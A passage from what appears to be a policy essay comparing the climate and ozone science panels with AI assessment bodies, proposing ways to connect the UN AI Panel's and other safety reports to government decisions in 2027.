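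The IPCC's reports and the ozone panels' reports both feed into scheduled negotiations, so scheduling cannot fully explain their different effects on policy. The climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target. Replacing fossil fuels also costs far more than replacing a refrigerant and affects nearly every industry. Scheduled negotiations help most when governments can use them to strengthen a rule and have an affordable way to comply.

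Copying the ozone timetable for AI would not by itself produce the ozone results. AI has few frontier developers, as in the ozone case, but almost everyone wants the product, as in the climate case. There is also no AI treaty whose limits governments could tighten.

### Connecting the AI assessments to decisions

The UN Panel has one real opportunity to influence policy in 2027, when the second Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May. The co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are to negotiate "common understandings" that will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. If the Panel again publishes its report five days before the meeting, delegates will already have settled their positions without it. Publishing in early March would give them two months to consider the report, though its evidence would be slightly older. The Panel could cover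 later developments in a short brief.

Governments could also agree to reply in writing to the Panel's main findings, each saying what it would do or why it would do nothing. The replies would not be binding, and some would be empty. But a finance ministry that had to answer would need to read the relevant section, and researchers, who now have to infer influence from speeches, could compare the replies with later laws.

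When a finding can trigger a policy decision, governments have more reason to fight over its wording, as they did over the IPCC's country groups. The Panel should therefore finish its text before the consultations begin, so that governments argue over their response instead of the evidence.

National governments and regulators can make such links without waiting for the UN. The European Commission could check the Safety Report's evidence whenever it revises the code of practice, and explain publicly which risks it added or left out. California's law already leaves limited room for such a link. From January 2027, it requires the state's technology department to review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of which models and developers it covers.
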